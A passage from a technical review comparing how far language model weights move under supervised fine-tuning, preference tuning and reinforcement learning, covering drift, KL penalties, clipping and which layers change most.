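| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO | 0.000003 | 0.812 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO | 0.00001 | 0.835 | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 0.000001 | 0.868 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SFT | 0.001 | 0.426 | 26% |

The SFT run shows no clear sign of drift, because its R² of 0.43 is about what a random walk produces. A weight that takes unrelated steps usually moves to one side by chance, and a straight line fits such paths with an average R² of about 0.44.

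The RLVR values are well above that baseline. For a rough estimate of the drift they require, suppose each path combines a steady drift with steps in unrelated directions. A median R² of about 0.8 then requires the drift to add up to about twice the random scatter by the end of the run. The update would be √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 times as long as η√T. That is a moderate excess, since complete agreement over 1,000 steps would make it about 32 times as long. But the drift would dominate from then on. Doubling the number of steps would make the update 1.9 times as long, compared with 1.4 times for a pure random walk.

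This is compatible with Sehanobish and Lovering's finding that the GRPO gradients of successive batches are nearly unrelated. Over 1,000 steps, a drift of that strength requires an average cosine of only about 0.004 between the gradients of different batches. Their measured cosines ranged from −0.03 to 0.04, so they don't show whether the gradients agree this weakly but persistently or not at all.

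Wang and colleagues' method could exaggerate the drift because it leaves out weights that never changed. In RLVR, rounding to bf16 can leave more than half of the model's weights unchanged. The remaining weights are partly those that happened to move farthest, and their paths look straighter. Keeping only the quarter that moved farthest would give even a pure random walk a median R² of roughly 0.75. But raising the learning rate tenfold, which makes many more weights change visibly, barely changed the median, so selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

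The comparison with SFT doesn't show that SFT paths would be less straight under the same conditions, because the SFT run used a different starting model, different data and a learning rate 1,000 times as high as most of the RLVR runs. At such a rate, a model may fit its data early and its weights may then wander, which would produce the low R² with any training method.

Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to noise in the reward. Every token in an answer gets the same right-or-wrong reward, so training penalizes good tokens in failed answers and rewards bad tokens in successful ones. Most of these errors cancel over many answers, and what remains is a steady push toward the patterns that successful answers share. Wang and colleagues prove that the average gradient stays close to a fixed direction if the model changes only slightly during training.

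To test this explanation, they added noise to SFT by reversing the training signal for randomly chosen tokens. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell when they added more noise. This supports their account, but reversing some of the signal also slows learning, so R² may have risen because the model spent more of the run moving towards a good fit. Their other controls are easier to interpret. The paths remained straight when they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent (0.810) and when they started from a model without earlier SFT (0.868), so straight paths require neither Adam nor a preceding SFT stage.

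### Extending the path beyond training

In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in whole matrices. They saved a checkpoint at each of 500 GRPO steps, found the single direction that captured most of each matrix's movement, and tracked the matrix's progress along it. A straight line fitted this progress with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices.

That figure is not good evidence of drift, because a pure random walk with as many dimensions as a weight matrix gives about 0.96. In the example matrix that Wei and colleagues show, the main direction holds 81% of the variation in the five strongest directions. This is not good evidence of drift either, because the main direction of such a random walk holds about 84%.

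Their extrapolations are more convincing. They estimated the main direction from the first 75 or 100 steps, extended it in a straight line to step 500 without further training, and tested the resulting models on the MATH benchmark.

| Model | Before RLVR | 500 steps of RLVR | Extrapolated from 15% to 20% of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
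| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% |

Extending the early movement raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 79.6% at the extrapolated step 100 to 85.6% at step 500. Extending random scatter should not improve a model, so the early steps contain a direction that keeps improving accuracy when a model moves farther along it. Real training may still end at different weights, since different weights can score equally well.

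Straight-line extrapolation also fails if it goes too far. Extending the line from the first 50 training steps of Qwen3-8B-Base to step 1,000 reduced accuracy to 22.7%, far below that of the base model. When Wang and colleagues extended a line through the checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, accuracy peaked around step 900 and then declined. A small error in the estimated direction causes an error in the weights that grows in proportion to the distance, and the best direction may itself change during training.

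### Longer training

Longer runs change more of the stored weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, the share of unchanged weights fell gradually during a PRIME run and seemed to settle near 80%. Wu and colleagues found the same decline during PPO training of a 1B and a 4B model from the EvolLM project. Accuracy fluctuated in those runs while the number of changed weights kept growing, so changing more weights did not reliably make the model more accurate.

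The flattening in the PRIME run does not show that the changes had reached a natural limit, because √T growth also flattens without ever stopping. Under √T growth, changing 20% of the weights takes about four times as many steps as changing 10%.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that training length matters mainly early on, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for over 20 times as many steps as the PRIME model, yet 86% of its weights didn't change. If the two runs had been otherwise alike, growth with the square root of the number of steps would have changed more than half of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights instead of 14%. But this comparison can't establish how distance depends on training length, because the runs also differed in model, data and algorithm. A difference in learning rate or number format could produce the same result.

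In Shiromani's measurements of Olmo 3, the weights moved nine times as far over the last million steps of the main pretraining stage as over the last 30,000 (92% against 10%). The longer span has 33 times as many steps, so the distance would be 5.8 times as large if it grew with the square root of the number of steps, and 33 times as large if it grew in proportion to that number. If the learning rate fell towards the end of the stage, as it usually does, the last 30,000 steps were smaller than the earlier ones, which would explain some of the excess over 5.8.

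### Batch size and weight decay

Batch size has no direct effect on the length of an Adam step, because Adam cancels out changes in gradient size. But doubling the batch halves the number of steps in one pass through a fixed set of examples. If the gradients from different steps are unrelated, this makes the total update shorter by a factor of √2.

Larger batches also average out more noise, so their gradients agree better, but not by enough to cancel the effect of having fewer steps. When the noise is much larger than the steady push, doubling the batch makes the push √2 times as large relative to the typical gradient, but only half as many steps apply it. The total drift therefore also shrinks by a factor of √2. Raising the learning rate by a factor of √2 would restore the original distance in both cases.

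For reinforcement learning, the relevant step count is the number of Adam updates, which may be larger than the reported number of training steps. Wang and colleagues' settings include rounds of 128 or 256 problems processed in batches of 64, which gives two or four updates per round. Two runs of 500 rounds each could differ in distance by a factor of √2 for this reason alone.

Weight decay, an optional part of AdamW, shrinks every weight slightly at each step by ηλw, where λ is often 0.1 or less. These changes all point towards zero, so they add up without cancelling, to a relative change of about ηλT. For 1,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001 and λ = 0.1, weight decay changes the weights by 0.01%, compared with 0.16% from unrelated gradients. For 10,000 updates at 0.00002, the figures are 2% and 10%. If the two changes are at right angles, the total in the second case is √(10² +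 2²) ≈ 10.2%. Altaf and Miahi and Belilovsky switched weight decay off, so it does not affect their results.

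## Do KL penalties, clipping and on-policy data keep the weights close?

Reinforcement learning usually limits how much the model's outputs may change, but the few direct tests suggest that these limits explain little of why its weight updates are small. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping from a GRPO run barely changed how many weights stayed the same, and other GRPO runs without a KL penalty moved the weights by only 0.03% to 0.23%. Training on the model's own answers may matter more, but much of the evidence comes from runs with unreported learning rates, and one key figure appears to use the wrong starting checkpoint.

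### What each safeguard limits

Most RLHF and RLVR algorithms maximise some version of

average reward − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the starting checkpoint. The KL term is the average of log(π_θ / π_ref) over answers sampled from π_θ, so it is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. A larger β keeps the outputs closer to the reference model's. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the penalty as protection against over-optimisation, because training starts from a capable model and optimising the reward too strongly can make it worse.

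If the model could represent any set of probabilities, the best solution would be

probability of an answer ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly half the time, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy is right 73% of the time, at a KL of 0.11 nats (units of the natural logarithm). With β = 0.1, it is right more than 99.99% of the time, at a KL of 0.69 nats. Reducing β further changes almost nothing, because almost no wrong answers remain.

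Developers now often use a far smaller β or none. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI compared KL coefficients by human ratings of the answers, and values of about 0.01 to 0.02 did best. *AGPO* (2026), a study of a GRPO variant, recommends setting β to zero. With β at 0, 0.0005 and 0.001, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 77.2%, 76.8% and 76.3% on the MATH benchmark.

Ratio clipping limits how far the model moves from the version that last sampled answers, not from the one that began training. For each token, the algorithm divides the current probability by the probability at the time of sampling. Once this ratio leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that would increase the reward, the token stops contributing to the gradient. Each new round of sampling resets the comparison, so many small changes can still add up to a large one. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because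 every ratio is then exactly 1.

Gradient clipping scales down the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a threshold. Adam cancels uniform changes in gradient size, so clipping hardly shortens ordinary steps and mainly limits the steps taken when the gradient briefly spikes. In one of Shiromani's DPO runs, which had no gradient clipping, the gradient norm jumped to 727, about 23 times the median of 32. If every weight's gradient grew by that factor, Adam's step would have grown from a typical 0.23η to about 1.9η, where η is the learning rate.

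### Why equal KL can mean different distances

KL divergence measures outputs, and its relation to the weights depends on the direction in which they move. For a small update Δθ, with all the weights in one long vector,

KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the output probabilities change when the weights move in each direction. The formula has no first-order term because KL is at its minimum of zero when the two models are identical.

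Take two directions with sensitivities of 100 and 0.01:

- a move of 0.01 along the first costs ½ × 100 × 0.01² = 0.005
- a move of 1 along the second costs ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005

A KL limit of 0.005 permits both moves, though one is a hundred times as long as the other. A KL penalty pulls the weights back towards the reference with a strength of β × sensitivity × distance, which is zero at the starting checkpoint, 1β for the short move and 0.01β for the long one. The penalty therefore mainly limits weight changes to which the outputs are sensitive, and does little to prevent other drift.

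Weights can move in some directions without changing the model's outputs, as in the rotations that Zhu and colleagues applied to attention matrices. A random rotation of this kind moves each matrix by around 141% of its norm while the KL stays at zero. Training would not normally make such a move, since it doesn't increase the reward, but it proves that a KL limit alone can't bound how far the weights move.

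The same mismatch appears in ordinary training. Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with three methods and measured how many times more each update changed the output probabilities than a random update of the same length did. For this model, a random update with relative norm r produces a KL of about 97.7 × r² nats per token on a fixed sample of web, chat, mathematics and code text. Multiplying this by the measured ratio gives the KL of the real update. For the first SFT run below, that is 35 × 97.7 × 0.0013² ≈ 0.006 nats per token.

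| Training | Learning rate | Steps | Relative norm | KL cost compared with a random update | Implied KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 600 | 0.13% | 35 times | 0.006 |
| SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 600 | 0.60% | 8 times | 0.028 |
| SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 600 | 3.7% | 6.7 times | – |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 600 | 0.032% | 509 times | 0.005 |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 600 | 0.29% | 92 times | 0.076 |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 600 | 3.0% | 25 times | – |
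| GRPO, β = 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | 0.034% | 300 times | 0.003 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | 0.095% | 294 times | 0.026 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 150 | 0.23% | 232 times | 0.12 |

The dashes mark updates too large for the small-update formula. At the lowest learning rate, SFT moved the weights four times as far as DPO for about the same KL. The middle SFT run moved them six times as far as the middle GRPO run, again for about the same KL. The same KL limit would therefore not have put these models at the same distance from the base. These figures are approximate, and they measure KL on a fixed text sample, whereas a penalty during training would measure it on the model's own answers.

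### The bound on a single step

Zhu and colleagues argue that on-policy reinforcement learning keeps the weights close even without an explicit penalty. They first bound how far one step can change the model's outputs, then use that to bound how far the weights move.

For the outputs, they treat a training step as fitting the model to an improved policy, in which each answer's probability is multiplied by exp(reward / β) and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. They prove that, for small steps, the KL between the updated model and the current one is at most about the KL between the improved policy and the current model. The improved policy is nearby because it only reweights answers that the reference policy already produces, whereas SFT may train the model toward answers from a very different source.

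For the weights, suppose that the step's KL is at most K and that every direction the update uses has a sensitivity of at least μ. Then, approximately,

‖Δθ‖ ≤ √(2K / μ)

With K = 0.005 and μ = 0.01, as in the example with two directions, the bound is 1. If μ, the lowest sensitivity, were 0.0001, the bound would be 10. The least sensitive direction in the update therefore determines how tight the bound is. Zhu and colleagues think measuring these sensitivities directly in large reasoning models would take too much compute, so we have no numerical value of the bound for a real training run.

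The proof also assumes that the model's log-probabilities vary smoothly with the weights and that each step finds the best available fit to the improved policy. Real training takes one Adam step instead. Any small enough step, including an SFT step, has a small KL, so the bound alone doesn't explain why SFT moves the weights farther.

In their argument, ratio clipping replaces the KL penalty when β = 0. If every token's ratio stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the KL for a whole answer is at most its number of tokens times −log(1 − ε). With ε = 0.2 and 1,000 tokens, that is 223 nats. For small steps, the bound shrinks to the order of ε² per token, or roughly 0.02 nats. The GRPO run at 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the table reached only 0.026 nats per token over 150 steps, so even the tighter bound would allow most of that change in a single step. Ratios can also leave the clipping range, because clipping stops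 a token's own loss term from moving its ratio farther out but doesn't stop updates from other tokens from doing so.

The larger gap is that each bound limits how far the model moves from its immediate predecessor, not from the starting checkpoint. Suppose two runs stay within the same limit by taking 1,000 steps, each with a KL of 0.000001 nats. If the first run's steps have unrelated directions, its weights end about 32 step lengths from the start, and the total KL is about 0.001. If the second run's steps all point the same way, its weights end 1,000 step lengths away, and the total KL is about 1, because KL grows with the square of the distance.

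Zhu and colleagues cite other work, including *RL's Razor* (2025) by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, as evidence that the finished model stays close in KL, but they do not claim to bound the final distance. They also found that KL stayed bounded during a run of DAPO, a relative of GRPO with ratio clipping but no KL penalty.

### Training without the penalty

The most direct test is in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a GRPO variant, once with a KL penalty and gradient clipping and once without them. Training left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and clipping, and 68.8% without them. If the weights and their movements both follow bell curves, this difference means the weights moved only about 4% farther without the penalty and clipping.

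This is good evidence against a large effect in that set-up, but it doesn't cover other penalty strengths. The paper doesn't give β, the clipping threshold or the learning rate for the two runs. If β was close to 0.001, the penalty may have had little influence. Counting unchanged weights is also only a crude substitute for measuring distance.

A KL penalty can be present in the code and have no effect. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes the common mistake of estimating KL from sampled answers and then differentiating the estimate. When the estimate is the plain log-ratio, its gradient averages to zero, because raising the probability of some answers must lower that of others. In the paper's experiments with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, this version did not restrain KL at any value of the penalty coefficient β. With correct versions, a larger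 β let the model reach the same reward at a lower KL. Comparing training with and without the penalty therefore shows its effect only if the gradient is implemented correctly.

Methods without a reference model also leave many weights unchanged. DPO compares the trained model's probabilities with those of a reference model, but SimPO doesn't use one. In runs that started from the same SFT version of Llama 3 8B, KTO, which keeps the reference, left 81.2% of the weights unchanged and SimPO left 86.5%, although the runs may have differed in learning rate and other settings. The main table in Mukherjee and colleagues' paper lists the 86.5% under a different model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, but the appendix gives 76.4% for that model. Either SimPO figure shows that high sparsity doesn't require a reference model.

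Zhu and colleagues' DAPO run on Qwen3-8B-Base provides similar evidence. It had no KL penalty and left 79.7% of the stored weights unchanged, almost the same as the 79.9% in another group's GRPO model built on the same base.

Shiromani's GRPO runs are more informative because they come with distance measurements. Without a KL penalty, they moved the weights by 0.034%, 0.095% and 0.23% as the learning rate rose from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. The released RLVR stages fall within that range, at 0.053% to 0.151%. If the gradients were unrelated from step to step and a typical weight were 0.02, these learning rates would move the weights by about 0.06%, 0.18% and 0.61% after 150 steps. The learning rate and the number of steps are therefore enough to keep the distance small without a KL penalty. However, these were short runs on a small model, and a penalty might matter more over thousands of steps, as drift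 builds up.

### The missing sweep of β

There appears to be no published reinforcement learning experiment that varies the KL coefficient β and reports the norm of the weight update. Among the papers that do vary β, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots reward against KL for PPO and a newer algorithm, and *AGPO* reports accuracy.

The nearest substitute is Shiromani's DPO runs, which started from the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B. A standard run with β = 0.1 moved the weights 0.14% in 600 steps, and a run with β = 5 moved them 0.12%. These runs don't isolate the effect of β, because the second also used a different loss, which averages the log-probabilities over an answer's tokens instead of adding them up. For a 200-token answer, β = 5 on the average is equivalent to β = 5 / 200 = 0.025 on the sum, which is a weaker setting than the standard run's 0.1.

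Shiromani also ran the standard loss with β = 5, a true fiftyfold increase. The published results don't include the final distance, but they include a measurement of 0.084%, so the weights moved at least that far. The increase in β therefore shortened the distance by at most about 40%.

Adam may explain why the effect is so weak. In DPO, a larger β scales up the gradient but also makes each preference pair lose influence sooner as the model learns to separate the two answers. Adam largely offsets both effects on gradient size, though β can still change the direction of the steps and therefore how much they cancel each other out.

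A KL penalty could also increase the distance from the starting weights indirectly, if it lets a developer use a higher learning rate. In Rajani and colleagues' high-learning-rate GRPO runs on OLMo 2, tighter clipping and a KL penalty made training somewhat more stable. The effect of the KL coefficient on distance, as opposed to sparsity, remains largely unmeasured.

### Does training on the model's own answers keep the weights close?

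Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training keeps KL small because the model learns from answers it already tends to give, while SFT can push it towards an arbitrary outside source. Mukherjee and colleagues argue similarly that learning from answers the model is already likely to give should require little change to its weights.

The second argument, that familiar answers move the weights less because their gradients are smaller, is weaker with Adam. The gradient that raises a token's score is 99 times as large when the token's probability is 0.01 as when it is 0.99, but Adam largely cancels that difference when all the gradients in a run are small. Smaller gradients alone therefore don't shorten the total distance the weights move, though familiar answers can still shorten it if they make successive steps cancel each other more.

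Mukherjee and colleagues support their view with the following comparison. They use "in-distribution" for training data that resembles what the model itself would write.

| Model | Training | In-distribution | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on its own filtered answers | yes | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | the same, in repeated rounds | yes | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO after SFT | yes | 81.4% |
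| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | no | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | no | 6.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | no | 7.7% |

The 7.7% figure for Zephyr almost certainly doesn't measure its DPO stage alone. Shiromani compared Zephyr with the SFT checkpoint from which its DPO training began and found that 26% of the stored weights were identical. Mukherjee and colleagues also count weights as unchanged if they differ by less than a set tolerance, so they would have found at least 26% for the same two checkpoints. They don't name their starting checkpoint. The likeliest explanation is that they used the Mistral 7B base model, in which case the figure includes Zephyr's SFT stage. This would be consistent with the 6% to 15% that they found for SFT.

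The paper also describes the comparison as DPO without prior SFT, but Zephyr did have an SFT stage. The text gives Zephyr's sparsity as 6.8% instead of 7.7%, and the table lists 6.8% for both Llama runs. The repetition may be a copying error, and the paper doesn't describe the Llama DPO run separately.

Even the corrected figure of 26% unchanged is low for preference tuning, so Zephyr's DPO stage did change unusually many weights. But another model in the same paper is a counterexample to the proposed explanation. It was trained directly from the Mistral 7B base model with ORPO, a preference method that uses neither a reference model nor a preceding SFT stage. That training was also out-of-distribution by the paper's own criterion, yet it left 76.9% of the weights unchanged.

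The 91.2% for filtered answers is equally hard to interpret without a learning rate. Mukherjee and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ in their DPO and PRIME experiments. At that rate, a weight of 0.02 needs about 120 steps in the same direction, or about 15,000 in unrelated directions, before its bf16 value changes. If the filtered-answer run used a similar rate, most weights would have stayed unchanged wherever the answers came from. By the bell-curve estimate, the repeated-rounds run moved the weights nearly four times as far, even though it also used the model's own answers.

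Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, separate the source of the answers from the way training uses them. They trained eight Llama and Qwen models with LoRA, going from SFT to GRPO in stages:

1. SFT on reference solutions
2. SFT on the model's own correct answers
3. the same stored answers, weighted by their reward minus the average reward for that question
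4. GRPO, with fresh answers and ratio clipping but no KL penalty

For each model and learning rate, all four methods used the same questions, batch size and optimiser settings. The first two methods behaved alike, and at intermediate learning rates their updates began to spread over more directions after about 25 steps. The last two concentrated their updates in fewer directions at every learning rate. This difference came from subtracting the average reward, not from switching to the model's own answers.

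This result also bears on Nikolich and colleagues' finding that offline GRPO stayed much closer to SFT than online GRPO did. Their offline version imitated the teacher whenever all its answers were correct. That may account for much of the resemblance to SFT, in which case the source of the answers would matter less. But Liu and colleagues compared the shape of LoRA updates, and two updates with different shapes can have the same length.

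Shiromani's runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B give a rough idea of what affects how far the weights move. SFT and DPO both started from the base model and used the same batch size, number of steps and dataset of answers by other models. SFT moved the weights 4 times as far as DPO at the lowest learning rate, twice as far at the middle one and 1.2 times as far at the highest. So DPO moved the weights less even though it didn't train on the model's own answers. Raising DPO's learning rate a hundredfold increased the distance 94-fold, a far larger effect than changing the method.

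The GRPO runs used different learning rates from the SFT runs and lasted only 150 steps, so the SFT figures here are interpolated from measurements. At GRPO's three learning rates, SFT would have moved the weights about 0.08%, 0.18% and 0.49% in 150 steps, roughly twice as far as GRPO's 0.034%, 0.095% and 0.23%. This difference includes the effects of training on the model's own answers, the different objective and the different data, since GRPO trained on school mathematics and SFT on general instructions. The gap between released SFT and RLVR stages is far larger, at a hundredfold.

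## Which layers and matrices change most?

Reinforcement learning and preference tuning change roughly the same share of weights at every depth of a model. They leave the normalisation weights almost untouched and change the embeddings and output head less than the layers in between. Studies of SFT agree less, partly because they measured different things. One found the largest changes in the middle layers and another in the last layers.

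A transformer turns each token into a vector with an embedding table, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and scores every possible next token with an output head. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block (MLP). In attention, the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens each token draws on, and the value and output matrices carry information from those tokens. The feed-forward block processes each token separately, usually with gate, up and down matrices. Normalisation weights rescale the vectors that pass between the blocks.

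### Reinforcement learning and preference tuning

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee and colleagues measured the share of unchanged weights by layer and by matrix in a DPO model and a PRIME model. The share was similar across the layers and matrices of both models. The only clear exception was the normalisation weights, which hardly changed.

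Wu and colleagues' result agrees with the even profile. They write that most reinforcement learning updates occur in the intermediate layers, but by "intermediate" they evidently mean all the layers between the embeddings and the output head, not just those in the middle. They contrast these layers with the embeddings and the output head, where updates were infrequent, and add that the amount of change in the intermediate layers does not depend on depth.

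Verma's relative norms for Qwen3-14B fit the same pattern. They were about 0.0011 for the attention and feed-forward matrices, 0.00046 for the output head, 0.00026 for the embeddings and almost zero for the normalisation weights. In the LoRA run on Qwen3-32B, they were 0.00017 for attention and 0.00015 for the feed-forward matrices. The other weights did not change, because LoRA added no matrices to them.

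The normalisation weights probably change so little because they are large. Adam moves weights by similar amounts whatever their size. A typical attention weight is about 0.02 and a normalisation weight is often around 1, so the same move is about 50 times smaller relative to the normalisation weight. Rounding to bf16 hides most of the remaining change. The next bf16 value above 1 is 1.0078, and a weight at 1 has to grow by about 0.0039 to round up to it. At a learning rate of 0.000001, that takes about 3,900 steps in the same direction.

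The embeddings change little for a different reason. A training step produces a gradient only for the embedding rows of tokens in the batch. If the rows in use changed by the same proportion as the attention and feed-forward matrices, and all other rows stayed fixed, Verma's 0.00026 would mean that training reached about 6% of the rows. That is roughly 9,000 of Qwen3's 152,000 tokens, a plausible vocabulary for mathematics problems.

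Rajani and colleagues found a less even pattern when they trained OLMo 2 7B Instruct with GRPO. They measured a normalised Frobenius norm for every attention and feed-forward matrix and found the largest updates in the query and key matrices of the middle layers. The value and output matrices changed less. The researchers suggest GRPO may change which tokens the model attends to while leaving the information it takes from them much the same, but they want to see the pattern in other models first.

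The four attention matrices in OLMo 2 7B all have the same number of weights, so matrix size can't explain this result. The architecture might, because OLMo 2 normalises its queries and keys before comparing them. Many other models don't do this, and the pattern may not hold for them. Verma's single figure for attention can't confirm or rule out the pattern because it combines all four matrices.

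### Supervised fine-tuning

Rajani and colleagues trained the same model with SFT and again found the largest attention updates in the query and key matrices, especially in the middle layers. The feed-forward matrices changed very little in the early layers and much more around the middle. The learning rates of the SFT and GRPO runs differed 50-fold. This doesn't affect comparisons between matrices within one run, so the similar query and key pattern is more informative than the difference in overall update size.

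Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a different profile. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 and Mistral models and added up the changes to the four attention matrices of each layer:

layer change = √(‖ΔW_query‖² + ‖ΔW_key‖² + ‖ΔW_value‖² + ‖ΔW_output‖²)

In OLMo 2 13B, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint and exceeded 0.10 in the last layer. Rajani and colleagues had found that the query and key matrices changed most in the middle layers of a closely related model.

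The two updates differ greatly in size, which may be part of the reason. Each layer of OLMo 2 13B has about 105 million attention weights, so a norm of 0.05 corresponds to a typical weight moving by 0.000005, and a norm of 0.10 to 0.00001. If those weights are about 0.02 in size, the relative norm was 0.02% to 0.05%, hundreds of times smaller than in the released SFT stages. The profile of such a small update may not hold for a full SFT stage.

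Zhao and colleagues suggest that the last layers change most because the training signal is strongest near the output and weakens as it passes back through the network. With Adam, though, larger gradients mostly don't produce larger steps. The last layers might instead change most because their gradients point in a more consistent direction from step to step. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring the gradients' directions in each layer.

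### One update on several measures

An update can look even on one measure and sharply peaked on another. Take a network with two layers:

- Layer A has 4 million weights, all of size 0.04.
- Layer B has 1 million weights, all of size 0.01.

Training moves every weight in both layers by 0.00005.

| Measure | Layer A | Layer B | Which layer changed more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement per weight | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | neither |
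| Absolute norm of the update | 0.10 | 0.05 | A, by a factor of 2 |
| Relative norm | 0.125% | 0.5% | B, by a factor of 4 |
| Share of weights changed, 32-bit | 100% | 100% | neither |
| Share of weights changed, bf16 | 0% | 100% | only B |

The absolute norm is 0.00005 times the square root of the number of weights, so it is higher for the larger layer. The relative norm divides the movement by the size of the weights, so it is higher for the layer with smaller weights. Smaller weights raise the share of bf16 weights changed even more. A weight of 0.04 has to move 0.00012 before its stored value changes, but a weight of 0.01 has to move only 0.00003.

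Cao and colleagues found larger absolute norms in feed-forward layers, while Verma found almost equal relative norms in attention and feed-forward blocks. The larger number of feed-forward weights is enough to reconcile these results. If individual attention and feed-forward weights in Qwen3-14B have similar magnitudes, Verma's update would have an absolute norm almost twice as large in the feed-forward blocks.

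The conflict between Rajani et al. and Zhao et al. is harder to settle. All the layers of a given OLMo 2 model have the same number of weights, so dividing by that number would not change the shape of either profile. Dividing by the norm of the starting weights could, but it would flatten Zhao et al.'s profile only if the norm of the starting attention weights were twice as large in the last layer as in the early layers.

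Training in bf16 without a 32-bit master copy can also affect which layers change most. Shiromani showed that, in this setup, weights larger than about 256 to 512 times the learning rate never change. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, this froze 99% of the weights at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, about 90% at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 36% to 46% at 5 × 10⁻⁵. A layer-by-layer profile of such a run would largely show where the small weights are.

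Rajani and colleagues trained in bf16. If their software kept no higher-precision master copy of the weights, rounding would have prevented GRPO from changing any weight larger in magnitude than about 0.0005. The query and key matrices might then stand out because they have more weights below that size. But the SFT run showed the same query and key pattern even though its much higher learning rate allowed far more weights to move, so rounding is less likely to be the whole explanation.

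### Does SFT or reinforcement learning change the output head more?

Wu and colleagues found that SFT changed the output head substantially, but reinforcement learning rarely changed it. They attribute this to SFT training directly on the given answers. Bai and colleagues, however, report that in Qwen3-14B reinforcement learning shifted the output head slightly more than SFT did. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly reshapes the output layer, while SFT spreads its changes more evenly.

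This second conclusion rests on tiny differences. Reinforcement learning changed 97.94% of the weights in the output head, and the two SFT runs changed 97.88% and 97.89%. The largest change reported anywhere in the model was 1,556 for reinforcement learning, about 1% more than the 1,541 and 1,545 for the SFT runs.

Like the totals from the same comparison, these values are far too large for the reinforcement learning run. The output head and the embedding table are the largest arrays in Qwen3-14B, with about 778 million weights each. Even if every weight in the output head had moved the greatest plausible distance, about 0.0006, the norm of the change would be about 16, a hundredth of the reported figure.

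The normalisation weights are another sign that Bai and colleagues did not compare the models with their real parent. They report that 55.23% of these weights changed in each of the three runs. Qwen3-14B has about 425,000 normalisation weights, so the three counts agree to within about 40. Separate runs whose learning rates differ by a factor of 50 are very unlikely to match this closely by chance. The simplest explanation is that none of the runs changed these weights, as in the other studies, and that the checkpoint used for comparison already differed from the parent in 55.23% of them.

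The better evidence therefore supports Wu and colleagues. Verma's reinforcement learning run also changed the output head less than half as much as the layers, in relative terms. But Wu and colleagues compared released models, whose developers generally use much higher learning rates for SFT. Raising one token's probability lowers all the others', so every row of the output head gets some gradient at each step. Higher learning rates would make more of the SFT updates large enough to survive bf16 rounding, so the difference may have nothing to do with the training objective.

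### Training only some of the layers

The matrices that move farthest may not contribute most to performance. When Rajani and colleagues used SFT to train only the query and key matrices, which move farthest, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell below that of the starting model. Compared with full SFT, the model lost less on GSM8K but did noticeably worse on all the other benchmarks.

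Rajani and colleagues also froze the middle feed-forward matrices, which earlier research had linked to factual knowledge, to see whether this would limit forgetting. The model kept its score on MATH-500 and improved on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but did poorly on the remaining tests. They consider the results inconclusive.

Zhao and colleagues got a clearer result by adding LoRA matrices to only some layers while keeping the number of trainable weights nearly constant. They divided each model into five equal segments from input to output and tested it on GSM8K.

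| Model | Best segments | Accuracy | Accuracy with LoRA in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | second | 37.5% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 13B | second to fourth | 30% | 27% |
| OLMo 2 32B | second and third | 32% | 29% |

Training only the last segment worked badly, giving 13.5% in OLMo 2 1B compared with 19% for LoRA in all layers. So although the last layers changed most in ordinary fine-tuning, they were a poor place to concentrate training. The gains of three percentage points are small, especially since Zhao and colleagues picked the best of several layouts, but the larger gain on the 7B model is more convincing.

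Exchanging the first or last fifth of the layers between the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 13B lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. Exchanging middle layers raised it by 0.3. Differences this small are weak evidence that any group of layers matters more than another.

### Stripes in the weight matrices

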